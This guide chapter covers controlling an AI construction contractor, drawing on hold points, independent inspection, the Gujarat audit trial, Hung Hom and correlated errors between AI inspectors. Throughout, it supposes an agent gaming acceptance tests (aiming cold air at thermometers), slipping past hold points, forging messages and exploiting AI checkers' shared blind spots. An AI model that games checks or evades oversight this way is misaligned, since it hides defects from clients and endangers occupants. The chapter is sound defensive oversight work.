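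In British highway practice, the designer, the checker and the authority then sign an "approval in principle" before detailed design begins. It records the loads, standards and methods of analysis. The designer and the checker certify the finished detailed design, and construction may not start until the authority has accepted the certificates. Any departure from the agreed basis makes the approval invalid until the authority agrees to a revision, which must show clearly what the designer has added and deleted.

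An AI contractor can change a drawing, the calculation behind it and the inspection plan together so that they still match. The client should therefore keep its own copy of the approved files, and inspectors should work only from that copy. To check whether a file the contractor supplies later matches the approved one, the client can compare their cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from each file's contents.

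Some design changes are unavoidable, and even those that look harmless can matter. Suppose the supplier runs out of 32 mm bars and the agent proposes 28 mm bars in the same positions. A bar's cross-section grows with the square of its diameter, so the new bars contain 23% less steel ((28 ÷ 32)² = 0.77). Small losses also add up. Ten changes that each reduce a column's strength by 2% leave it with 82% of its original strength (0.98¹⁰ = 0.82). The checker should therefore review each change when it arrives and also recalculate the whole current design at intervals.

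A change request should state what will change, why, and which calculations and checks the change affects. The contract should treat an unanswered request as refused. Otherwise an agent could send 30 requests at 2 a.m. and treat any that are unanswered by morning as approved.

### Writing criteria that someone can measure

A contract that asks for "good workmanship" leaves room for dispute even if the design is sound. A usable acceptance criterion gives a quantity, a tolerance, a method of measurement, a sample and a consequence. The table gives such criteria for three parts of the data hall. Its figures are invented, and a real project would take its own from its design and product data.

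| Vague requirement | Quantity and tolerance | Method | Sample | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplers must be tight | Torque of at least 270 newton metres; each bar within 2 mm of its full depth in the sleeve | Client's calibrated wrench; ruler against a paint mark on the bar | Five from each section of steel, which the inspector picks before the pour | Contractor corrects the whole section, the inspector checks all of it, and the pour waits |
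| Concrete must be strong | Average of at least 40 megapascals (MPa) after 28 days for each pour; no sample below 36 MPa | Independent laboratory crushes cylinders that the inspector fills on site | Three deliveries per pour, which the inspector picks | Contractor pays for drilled cores, and strengthens or replaces the concrete if they fail too |
| Cooling must be adequate | No reading above 26.5 °C where air enters the servers (a limit of 27 °C less 0.5 °C for thermometer error), at 500 kilowatts of heat with one cooling unit off | Client's thermometers, with heaters standing in for servers | 24 hours at 20 places that the client picks | Contractor corrects the fault and repeats the whole test before handover |

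The last column matters as much as the numbers. Without an agreed consequence, a failed check only opens a negotiation, usually at the moment when delay costs the client most. (How much money the client should hold back is a matter for a later section.)

### Meeting the wording and missing the purpose

An agent instructed to pass these checks may find an easy way to meet their wording without achieving their purpose. If a damaged thread jams a coupler, the wrench can show full torque with the bar only halfway in, which is why the coupler row also requires a depth measurement. Concrete can reach 40 MPa in the laboratory, yet the steel can still rust within years if the agent left too little concrete over the bars. An agent could pass the cooling test by aiming cold air at the thermometers or scheduling the test for January. An agent that treats passing the test as its goal can arrive at such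 a workaround simply by trying adjustments until the readings are right.

One remedy is to use both performance and material criteria. Performance criteria measure what the finished building does, such as keeping servers cool. They leave the contractor free to choose the means and can expose a bad design, but a one-day test can't show whether the building will last for decades. Material criteria fix what goes into the work, such as the grade of steel, the concrete mix and the depth of concrete over the bars. They catch shortcuts whose effects would take years to show, but a contractor can meet all of them and still build a bad design.

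Aneha's buildings show why neither material criteria nor performance tests can replace the design check. Builders could have used exactly the steel and concrete on his drawings, and the buildings would have met the material criteria. A performance test can't reproduce an earthquake either, so checking whether a building would withstand one requires independent recalculation of the design.

The criteria should also limit side effects. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) counts an agent's work as verifiable only if outside evidence covers its important side effects as well as its success. A cooling system can meet a 26 °C criterion while using twice the expected electricity, which the client pays for, so the contract needs a limit on power use too.

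The client can add a general clause that the hall must be fit to house 500 kilowatts of servers for, say, 25 years. Operators may resist it because insurers often refuse to cover such promises. A court may also take years to decide what the clause means. It is useful for covering gaps that nobody foresaw, but measurable criteria are easier to enforce.

### Rights to write into the contract

The client also needs a legal right to make the checks, and should get it before signing, while the operator still wants the job. *PC-QA1B Quality Management Requirements* (2025), from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, is a useful model. It was written for major projects with human contractors, so it needs some additions for an AI contractor.

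- Access without notice. The department may inspect, test, audit and photograph the contractor's work. It gives five business days' notice before auditing the quality management system, but none before auditing technical procedures or the work itself. If machines run all night, the right of access has to cover the night as well.
- Samples and opening up. The South Australian contractor delivers required samples to a place that the client names, and the client stores them. The data hall's client should also have the right to take its own samples and to open up the work, which means cutting into finished work to see what is inside. A common arrangement is for the client to pay if the work proves sound and the contractor to pay if it doesn't.
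- Raw data in open formats. South Australia asks for quality records as PDFs and, where applicable, in the native format of the software. A PDF of a coupler log may leave out the time of each reading and any later edits, while a native file may open only in the operator's own program. The client should ask for the original readings every day, in a format that any common software can read.
- Notice of changes to the AI. The duty to announce a new model should extend to instructions, tools and memory because, as Zhu and Cai point out, new commands or a different form of feedback can alter results while the model stays the same. Japan had a similar problem with its approved calculation programs, because developers went on correcting and updating them after approval and designers ended up using versions that the ministry had never examined.
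- Control of the acceptance tests. The operator should know the criteria in advance, but the client should choose the items, the time, the instruments and the laboratory. The agent should have no means of changing the sensors, the test software or the stored results.

Another clause protects the client when its inspector makes a mistake. Under the South Australian rules, the contractor remains fully responsible even if the client approved its quality plan, released a hold point or missed a defect during an inspection. Without such a clause, the AI contractor's operator could argue that the client accepted the data hall's undersized piles when its inspector released them.

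## Choosing inspectors the builder cannot influence

Even a client with full rights to inspect may get worthless inspections, because inspectors can depend on a builder in several ways. Organisational independence means the inspector does not work for the builder or its parent company. Financial independence means the builder controls neither the inspector's fee nor the inspector's chance of another job. Informational independence means the builder did not choose or prepare the evidence. Technical independence means the inspector's methods, instruments and AI models differ enough from the builder's to avoid repeating its mistakes.

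An inspector can be independent of the builder in some ways and not in others. Suppose the client pays an outside engineer to check the data hall's couplers, and the engineer looks only at photographs that the AI contractor took. The contractor neither employs nor pays the engineer, but it still decides which couplers the engineer sees.

### What the rules require

Most rules on inspectors' independence deal with employment and money. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, sorted these bodies into three types. A type A body has no part in designing, making, supplying, installing, buying, owning, using or maintaining the things it inspects. A type B body is a separate department that inspects only for its own parent organisation. A type C body may belong to a company that designs or builds the things it inspects, and may also inspect for outsiders,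 but the same person may not build and inspect the same item. The client of an AI contractor should ask for type A, since the operator's own quality department could qualify as type B.

The International Building Code, a model code that most American states have adopted in some form, requires "special inspections" of critical work such as piling, welding and structural concrete. The owner or the owner's agent, not the contractor, must hire the agency that does them, and the local building official must approve it. The agency must be independent of the contractor and disclose possible conflicts of interest. The code makes an exception where the contractor is also the owner, so an operator that built a data hall on its own land and then sold it could have hired every special inspector itself. A buyer should therefore ask who paid for the inspection reports.

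Neither set of rules does much to make an inspector technically independent, since both date from a time when builders and inspectors were people.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on what happens when the inspected party pays the inspector comes from a two-year randomised trial involving factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

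Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions on three visits a year and report to the state pollution board. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for a false report. Despite these safeguards, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while the researchers estimated the actual cost at roughly 40,000 for a typical textile plant.

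The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The old system continued at 240 of them, and the researchers changed four things at the other 233.

- Random assignment. The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- Central payment. A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees whatever the report said, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
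- Back-checks. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about 10 days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew that this could happen.
- Pay for accuracy. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

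Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while back-checkers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of their readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19% of back-check readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new arrangements cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

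In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner waste water. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the pollution board used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for extreme violations.

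Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it had an effect of its own, but they did not randomise its timing. They also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over time.

A client could copy most of this for the data hall. The client would choose the inspector and pay a flat fee high enough to cover real measurements. A different inspector would repeat one inspection in five, which means eight of the 40 piles and six of the 30 pours. Any bonus should depend on how closely the two inspectors' readings agree. A bonus for each defect found would encourage false alarms, and a bonus for keeping to the schedule would encourage inspectors to pass bad work.

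A factory chimney can still be checked 10 days later, but concrete may cover a steel cage within hours of its inspection, so the back-check has to take place before the client releases the hold point. The pressure on the inspector may also be weaker than it was in Gujarat, where the plants wanted clean reports, because a client who will occupy the hall wants to hear about faults. That protection disappears if the client plans to sell the hall quickly or the client's project manager earns a bonus for opening on time.

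### Insulation that passed through many checks

A system with several layers of inspectors can still fail, as British home insulation did. Under the Energy Company Obligation, energy suppliers pay for insulation in low-income homes. Certification bodies approve the installers and audit some of their work, and the national accreditation service, UKAS, checks the certification bodies. TrustMark, a government-endorsed company, registers the firms and audits a sample of finished projects, and a "retrofit coordinator" oversees each job.

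The National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025) gives the results of 758 inspections of randomly chosen homes under the two current schemes. Major faults that needed repair were found in 98% of the homes with external wall insulation and 29% of those with internal wall insulation. That implied 22,000 to 23,000 homes with faulty external insulation and 9,000 to 13,000 with faulty internal insulation. Many of the faults could let in water or cause mould, and 6% of the external jobs put the household's health or safety at immediate risk. By mid-September 2025, installers had fully repaired 2,934 homes.

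The coordinators were supposed to act as a check on the installers, but installers often hired and paid them, and some coordinators worked for the same business. A coordinator who rejected bad work could lose the next job, just as a strict auditor could in Gujarat. Until April 2025, officials had not agreed to make coordinators visit the site.

The certification bodies depended on installers for information. The standard required them to audit between 3% and 7% of each installer's external wall jobs, and UKAS confirmed that they had done enough audits for the number of jobs in their records. UKAS later found that those records showed fewer jobs than TrustMark's database, possibly because installers had under-reported their work to avoid audits. Installers could also register with several certification bodies at once, so each body knew little about the installer's past work and was more likely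 to audit at the lowest rate.

Even 3% of 23,000 homes is almost 700 audits, and if 98% of the homes were faulty, auditors should have come across hundreds of bad jobs. Small samples therefore can't be the whole explanation. Either auditors overlooked many of the faults, or their findings never reached anyone who could see the pattern. The National Audit Office describes several obstacles to seeing it. TrustMark received more than 30 forms per project, its analytical systems were not all working until late 2024, and the auditing bodies had no common scale for the severity of a fault until March 2025. Installers may also have found it cheaper to repair the few homes that auditors visited than to do every job properly.

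Comparable audits of two other programmes, which the government funded directly, found major faults in only 12% of external wall insulation. The department had appointed an agent to oversee those programmes, and their grants went to councils and housing associations. The programmes differed in too many other ways to credit the oversight alone, but the comparison shows that installers could do much better work.

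The data hall's client can avoid some of these problems with little extra work. The client should count the piles and couplers from the approved drawings instead of asking the contractor how many there are. One named person should receive every inspection result. If an inspector finds a bad coupler, that person should ask how many others are likely to be bad before accepting the repair.

### When two AI models make the same mistake

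An AI inspector that the client hires and pays may still make the same mistakes as the AI contractor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

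A different brand name is weak evidence that two models are independent. When one of Google's models and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

Similarity also affects how AI systems judge each other's work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of this correlation arose because accurate models resemble each other, and it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, once accuracy was taken into account.

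In one case reported by Goel and colleagues, a judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model got 51% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

The models in both studies are now old, but newer work has similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the other models often outvoted the correct answer. A client who polls several AI inspectors and follows the majority could have the same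 problem.

Using a fresh copy of the builder's model as the inspector does not help much either. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images. Models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even in a new session that hid who had written them.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on tasks such as mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Checking improved results most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked itself. Stronger models gained less from checking themselves and were more useful as checkers of other families.

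The inspector also has to be capable enough to catch the mistakes of the builder it checks. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had one inexpensive model check school mathematics by models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers but 55% of those from a model 28 times larger, whose mistakes were subtler. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same tendency in advanced mathematics. On harder problems, Rajput and colleagues cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to between 5% and 9% by using stronger checkers. One of the stronger checkers rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected some correct ones.

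None of these studies tested building work, but they give a client good reason to treat agreement between two AI systems as weak evidence until someone has measured how often they fail together.

### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose the AI contractor installs 10% of the 2,000 couplers wrongly, a much higher rate than in the earlier examples. An independent inspector that misses 20% of these 200 bad couplers leaves 40 in place. An inspector that shares the contractor's blind spot and misses 60% leaves 120. If neither rejects any good couplers, 2.2% of the couplers the independent inspector accepts are bad (40 of 1,840), compared with 6.3% for the other inspector (120 of 1,920).

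The difference grows when the client orders more inspections. Suppose that every copy of the builder's model misses the same 100 of the 200 errors, and that each copy also misses 20% of the other 100. One copy then misses 120 errors, as before. A second copy catches 16 of the 20 errors that the first missed among the detectable ones, but none of the 100 that every copy misses.

| Inspections of all 2,000 couplers | Bad couplers left |
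|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| One copy of the builder's model | 120 |
| Two copies | 104 |
| Three copies | 101 |
| One copy, then one independent inspector | 24 |
| One independent inspector | 40 |
| Two inspectors, independent of the builder and of each other | 8 |

After three inspections by copies of the AI contractor, the client would still have 101 bad couplers, even though the three reports would agree almost perfectly with each other and with the contractor's log.

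### Why use an AI inspector at all

Even the inspector with the blind spot found 80 bad couplers, whereas a person who tested 100 at random would find about 10 bad ones. Once the client has set up cameras and software, an AI inspector can examine every coupler at little extra cost and at any hour. A client who can afford only a few human visits may therefore catch more defects with an imperfect AI inspector than without one.

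The human sample has a different use. If the person finds 10 bad couplers in 100, the client learns that roughly 10% of all the couplers are bad, whatever the AI inspector overlooked. The sensible arrangement is to have the AI inspector search everything and a person measure how much it misses. (The next section but one covers how large the human sample should be.)

The inspector's model should come from a different family than the builder's and be at least as capable. The operator has to disclose which model it uses, and the client should then test both models, for example on 200 old inspection records with known answers. If each model gets 10% wrong and their errors are unrelated, there should be about two records that both get wrong. If there are 12, the client should look for another inspector.

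Like any other inspector, an AI inspector must work from the client's own copy of the approved drawings and from evidence the client has gathered, such as readings from the client's own torque wrench.

The AI contractor should have no direct contact with the AI inspector. Confident wording swayed the AI judges in the customer-service tests described earlier, and a contractor's report could sway an inspector in the same way. Files can also contain hidden instructions to the AI that reads them, a risk that Zhu and Cai mention for agents that operate computers. The client should pass on only the measurements and images the inspector needs.

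Information passing from the inspector to the contractor can also do harm. The contractor has to know which couplers failed so that it can fix them, but the contract should forbid the operator from training its model on the inspector's verdicts. Such training teaches the model to avoid only the errors the inspector notices. When Rajput and colleagues trained a small model on a checker's corrections, the model got worse. Throughout the run, the checker counted about 3% of the final answers as wrong, while the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single run on mathematics problems, but the gap was far too large to treat an inspector's own pass rate as proof that the inspector is good at finding errors.

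### Testing the inspector with known defects

The client can find out what an inspector misses by planting defects and counting how many the inspector reports. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical version by the economist David Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor notices.

In the data hall, the client's engineer could loosen 30 couplers after the contractor finishes a section and before the inspector arrives. If the inspector finds 24 of them, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 63% to 90%. An inspector with the blind spot from the example would find about 12, so the test can distinguish between the two inspectors.

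The result also helps estimate how many real defects remain. If the same inspector reports 40 loose couplers that nobody planted, there were probably about 50, so the inspector missed about 10. Because the detection rate is uncertain, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 24.

This estimate is reliable only if planted defects are as hard to find as real ones, and they may well be easier. Loosening a coupler, for example, does not test whether the inspector misreads the drawing the same way the builder does. The client should model some of the planted defects on mistakes the contractor has made, and have a person recheck couplers that the AI inspector has passed. In a random sample of 300 passed couplers, the person would expect to find about 19 bad ones if the inspector shared the builder's blind spot and about 7 if it did not.

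Human inspectors should take the same test, because they get tired and take things for granted. The test is easier to run often with an AI inspector, because the client can mix old photographs of known defects with the new ones without touching the building.

Planting physical defects takes more care, because any that are forgotten stay in the building. The practice cage described earlier is the safest place for them. If the client plants any in the permanent works, the engineer should photograph and number each one, hide the list from both the contractor and the inspector, and correct every defect on it before anyone pours concrete.

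## Stopping the work before it is covered up

A loose coupler takes a few minutes to tighten before a concrete pour, but afterwards someone has to break out the concrete to reach it. Hold points, where work must stop until it has been inspected, only help if the contractor actually stops.

### From notice to release

American nuclear plants have strict inspection rules. Criterion X in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the federal regulation for licensing the plants, requires someone other than the people who did the work to inspect it. If the plan includes mandatory hold points, the job's documents must show where they are, and work may not continue past one without the consent of the licence applicant's designated representative. If nobody can inspect the finished item, the criterion requires monitoring of the methods, equipment and people instead.

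Criterion X leaves the day-to-day procedure to others. The 2025 specification for major projects from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport supplies one in detail. For pour 12 of the data hall, it would work like this:

1. Notice. Every week the contractor sends a schedule of the hold points due in the next fortnight. When the steel for pour 12 is ready, the contractor inspects it first and notifies the client only if it complies. The default notice is one business day plus reasonable travel time. Masterspec, a New Zealand company that writes standard specifications, recommended two working days in 2017.
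2. Evidence. The contractor has not reached the hold point until the client has all the information showing that the work complies. For pour 12 that would include the coupler readings, the steel certificates and the number of the approved drawing. If something is missing, the contractor has to give notice again.
3. Inspection. The client must attend at the notified time. If the client has hired an independent verifier to attend, the client decides within one business day of the verifier's recommendation.
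4. Release or refusal. The client either releases the hold point or tells the contractor why not and what might put it right. After a refusal the whole procedure starts again. NZTA makes the acceptance of any repair a hold point of its own.
5. Record. The form shows the place, the date and time, who did the check, the outcome, and anything such as weather that might have affected it.

If no one responds by the end of the notice period, the contractor may proceed past a witness point at its own risk, but it may not proceed past a hold point until that point is released. An AI contractor's software must treat the two differently. The South Australian client may delegate the power to release hold points, but the data hall's contract should forbid delegating it to the operator or to any AI the operator runs.

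### Where to put the hold points

Masterspec advises using hold points sparingly, but highway engineers still use quite a lot of them. MoDOT's *Hold Points*, a list from Missouri's transport department, has 30, eight of them just before concrete is poured. For a drilled shaft (the American term for a bored pile), Missouri stops work before the contractor pours the concrete. It stops work again before a column is built on top, so that the engineer can check the results of an ultrasonic test.

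A client can choose hold points by asking whether the next step hides the work, what a repair would cost afterwards, and whether a later test could find a fault. The answers below are judgements about the invented data hall.

| Work | Does the next step hide it? | Repair afterwards | Could a later test find a fault? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel cage of a pile | Yes, concrete does | An extra pile and a redesigned foundation | An integrity test finds bad concrete, but not a bar that is too thin | Hold point |
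| Couplers in the bottom layer of a slab | Yes, the top layer of steel does | Break out and recast concrete | Only after opening up | Hold point before the top layer |
| Fire seals around cables | Yes, plasterboard does | Cut and patch the board | Yes, by opening up a few | Hold point for the first room, witness points after that |
| Joints in cooling pipes | Yes, insulation does | Strip the insulation | Yes, a pressure test finds leaks | Witness point |
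| Exposed cable trays | No | Unbolt and refit | Yes, by looking | Check at handover |

The second row is easy to get wrong. A client who assumes that only concrete hides steel will inspect on the morning of the pour, when a dense mat of bars already covers the bottom couplers.

### How long a delay is worth

A rough calculation shows how much waiting a hold point can justify. Let p be the chance that the work contains a defect that needs repair, and d the chance that the inspection finds it. R1 is the cost of repair before covering and R2 the cost afterwards. Without a hold point, the expected repair bill is p × R2. With one, it is p × d × R1 for the defects the inspector finds, plus p × (1 − d) × R2 for those the inspector misses. The saving is the difference between the two bills, so the client should hold when

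p × d × (R2 − R1) > the cost of waiting, including the inspector's fee.

Suppose a pour has a 5% chance of covering a serious defect, an inspector would find that defect 80% of the time, and the repair costs $2,000 before the pour and $150,000 after it. Inspecting before the pour then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.80 × $148,000 = $5,920. If idle machines and people cost $1,000 an hour and the inspector's fee is small, that saving justifies a delay of almost six hours.

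The quality of the inspection matters as much as the risk of a defect. If the inspector only glances at the steel before signing, and d falls to 10%, the saving drops to $740. The machines still stand idle for just as long, so a hold point with a careless inspection can easily be worse value than no hold point.

The formula assumes that somebody eventually finds and repairs every defect. If nobody would, R2 has to represent the cost of having a weaker building, which is hard to estimate and could be far more than $150,000.

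The calculation also treats each pour separately, although copies of one AI model may repeat a misreading in all 30. Suppose the 5% is the chance of such a repeated error, and nobody would otherwise notice it until the last pour had set. Catching it at the first pour saves 30 × $150,000 less one $2,000 repair, or $4,498,000. Multiplying by 0.05 and 0.80 gives an expected saving of $179,920. The first pour of each type therefore justifies a much longer stop and a much more thorough inspection than the fifteenth.

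### Hung Hom station

In May 2018 Hong Kong newspapers reported that workers extending Hung Hom railway station had cut the threads off reinforcing bars so that the bars looked screwed into couplers when they were not. By then the main structure had been complete for about 18 months and test trains had run through it. MTR Corporation, the railway company, was managing the project for the government, and Leighton was the contractor. The station's two large concrete slabs span between deep underground walls, and couplers join the steel across many of the joints.

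Hartmann and Hansford (2020), in *Final Report of Commission of Inquiry into the Construction Works*, confirmed that workers had cut some bars and concluded that the practice affected no more than 2% to 3% of them. Inspectors caught some of it at the time. In December 2015, assistant inspector Andy Wong found two severed threaded ends on the floor near a cutting machine, and then five badly installed bars in the bottom layers of the upper slab. Workers repaired the bars immediately.

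To find out how bad the rest was, a task force opened up both slabs at randomly chosen places and used ultrasound to measure how far each bar ran into its coupler. Each bar needed to run in 40 mm, but the task force accepted a reading of 37 mm because the instrument could be wrong by 3 mm. Of 183 valid measurements, 48 (26%) failed. Five of the 48 bars had been cut, as the newspapers had reported. The other 43 failed because of ordinary poor workmanship; 38 had not gone in far enough, and five were intact but not connected to anything.

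Government advisers later gave higher estimates of 700 shortened bars (3.3%) and 1,900 unconnected couplers (8.9%), Yau and Tsang reported in the South China Morning Post. In the opened-up sample, 4.4% of the bars were unconnected.

Engineers disagreed about the danger. The task force discounted general coupler connections by 36.6% in the upper slab and 33.2% in the lower one when it calculated the strength of the joints. Three of the four independent structural experts at the later hearings thought this far too pessimistic and considered the station safe as built. The fourth agreed with the government that it needed strengthening to comply with the building code. Hartmann and Hansford were satisfied that the station would be safe once the strengthening was finished.

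The project did have hold points. Leighton was supposed to submit one form asking MTR to inspect the steel and another before each pour, and both companies were supposed to sign them. When MTR looked for the forms for the tunnels and train sidings next to the station, it found fewer than half.

| Area | Steel inspection forms found | Pre-pour forms found |
|---|---|---|
| North approach tunnels | 21 of 64 | 13 of 59 |
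| South approach tunnels | 23 of 42 | 27 of 44 |
| Train sidings | 287 of 659 | 344 of 611 |

In all, 764 of 1,479 forms were missing. A missing form does not prove that nobody inspected the work. Photographs, diaries and WhatsApp messages helped to confirm nearly all the essential inspections in the tunnels, though not in the sidings. But a message arranging a visit does not show whether the steel was right.

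The procedure had broken down gradually, for ordinary reasons. One Leighton engineer said the forms needed a three-colour photocopier and were hard to correct. Engineers began to phone or message MTR when steel was ready, promising to send the form later, and MTR's staff accepted this because they wanted to cooperate and keep the job moving. Many forms never arrived. Others came in large batches, and inspectors had to fill them in from notes and photographs long after the event.

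MTR's construction manager knew about the backlog by May 2015 and proposed a register of missing forms, but did not refuse to inspect when a form was missing. Leighton's project director told the inquiry that a refusal would have made his company put more people on the paperwork. Nobody on MTR's side tried this, although it would have taken almost no effort.

The inspections that did take place were poor at finding bad couplers. Inspectors came after all the bars were in position and mostly checked by eye. A bar with its threads cut off and its end pushed into a coupler looks much like one that is properly screwed in. Even the official test (no more than two threads should show) was hard to apply underground in artificial light. The forms recorded only an inspection of the top layer, so they did not show who had checked the bottom layer or when.

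It was unclear who was supposed to check the couplers. An MTR engineer who inspected the upper slab's steel said he had not been formally assigned to check them, and a senior inspector said his superior had told him to leave them to the engineers. MTR's general manager nevertheless told the inquiry that the team had checked every connection in that slab.

The clearest failure was at four joints in the north approach tunnels, for which no inspection forms existed. At three of them, Leighton had to connect its bars to another contractor's couplers, but the bars had parallel threads and the couplers had tapered threads, so they did not fit. The two companies held more than 20 coordination meetings without resolving the mismatch, and workers cast the joints anyway. Water came through one of them within about two weeks, and Leighton eventually had to break out the concrete and redo the connections.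 A hold point would almost certainly have worked here, since an inspector who tried to screw in a few bars by hand would have noticed that they did not fit.

### Records made afterwards

In June 2018 MTR tried to calm the public with a report to the government. MTR put the number of couplers joining the upper slab to the walls at about 23,500 and said the inspection records showed no anomalies. But Leighton had earlier cut down the top of one wall and replaced its couplers with continuous bars, so many of the couplers MTR counted did not exist. The people compiling the report seem not to have known about the change.

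Because nobody had kept proper records during the work, MTR staff assembled a spreadsheet from site photographs and other leftover material. They then turned it into individual checklists, which they signed and backdated by more than a year to February 2017. The checklists certified the correct installation of couplers that nobody had installed, although a note at the foot of each described it as retrospective. Leighton made similar checklists without the note, dated them to match the inspection forms, and showed them to officials. MTR's former projects director told the inquiry that no one should ever do anything like that.

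An AI contractor could have filed all 1,479 forms on time even if nobody had looked at the steel. At Hung Hom, gaps in the paperwork led MTR to investigate the tunnels and sidings, but the data hall's client might never get that warning. The client should keep a separate list of the releases its own inspectors issued and compare it with the contractor's file every week.

Hartmann and Hansford also suggested an earlier hold point, before anyone starts fixing steel, to confirm that the couplers are in place, exposed and undamaged. This would deal with one likely reason for cutting bars, since a bar won't go into a damaged or misaligned coupler. For a slab in the data hall, the client would stop the work three times: before steel fixing, after the bottom layer, and before the pour. The first two inspections could be short. At the second and third, the inspector would use the wrench and the paint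 marks in the acceptance criteria instead of counting threads.

### The Edinburgh schools

At Hung Hom, the client's side had inspectors but let the procedure lapse, while in Edinburgh the public client had hardly any independent inspection of the building work.

In January 2016 a storm brought down an outer brick wall at Oxgangs Primary School in Edinburgh. Nobody was hurt, but the city closed 17 schools that spring while engineers checked and repaired them. The Scottish Government's *Building standards compliance and enforcement review* (2018) identifies the main cause as incorrectly installed wall ties, the metal strips that hold the outer layer of brick to the wall behind it. Both ends of a tie have to sit in mortar, or the wind can pull the outer layer off.

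The architect John Cole led an independent inquiry, which reported in February 2017. He found that the ties at Oxgangs did not extend the required minimum of 50 mm into the brickwork, particularly in the outer layer. At other schools, engineers found ties missing at the tops of walls. Scottish councils told the inquiry of similar defects in a significant number of other recently built schools, so one careless bricklaying gang can't have caused them all.

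A private partnership had financed and built the Edinburgh schools under a contract with the council. Cole criticised the arrangement's lack of independent scrutiny. The council relied on the partnership to deliver sound buildings, the partnership relied on the building contractor, and the contractor's supervision missed the problem with the ties. The council had no clerk of works of its own to check the walls as they went up.

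With a single hold point at the end of the bricklaying, the inspector would have caught very little, because each new course of bricks hides the ties below it. The inspector has to come earlier. One good time is when the inner wall is standing with its ties sticking out, because the inspector can then check with a tape measure that they are long enough to cross the gap and reach 50 mm into the outer bricks. Another is when the outer wall is about a metre high and the inspector can lift a few freshly laid bricks to see where the ties have ended up. Both checks take minutes and can prevent months of rebuilding the wall of an occupied school.

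### Making the release block the next step

On a conventional site, a signature works as a release because people respect it, but at Hung Hom people gradually stopped respecting signatures. The data hall's client should make it hard for the next step to happen without a release, even if the AI contractor is mistaken about having one.

A concrete pour is easiest to stop at the supplier. The client, the operator and the concrete plant would agree that no truck leaves for the site until the plant has a release code from the client. Each code would work once, for one numbered pour and one version of the drawings, and would expire after a few hours. The client's inspector would issue it from a system that the agent cannot log in to. The plant would check the code by calling a number the client supplied, because an agent could send a convincing fake message, much as a model in AISI's test created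 fake accounts.

The agent should also be instructed to accept only the code as a release. An inspector's "looks good" in a chat, a pass from an AI inspector, an expired deadline or last week's release for a similar pour must not count. These instructions will prevent some honest mistakes, but they can't replace the block at the concrete plant, because the operator can change them and the agent may misapply them.

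An agent that can place orders could buy concrete from another plant. If the inspector locks the concrete pump and keeps the key, that concrete is harder to pour. The client can also compare the plant's invoices, the delivery dockets and the list of releases. If the client has released 11 pours and the site has received concrete for 12, someone should inspect the site that day.

Soil is harder to control, since an excavator can bury a pipe with earth that is already on site. The client could put a barrier across the trench or, if the manufacturer's system allows it, have sole control over the machine's access to that area. Where neither is practical, the contract should require the operator to uncover anything it buried without a release and to pay for doing so, even if the work turns out to be sound. Otherwise an operator that is confident in its machines may decide that skipping the inspection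 is worth the risk.

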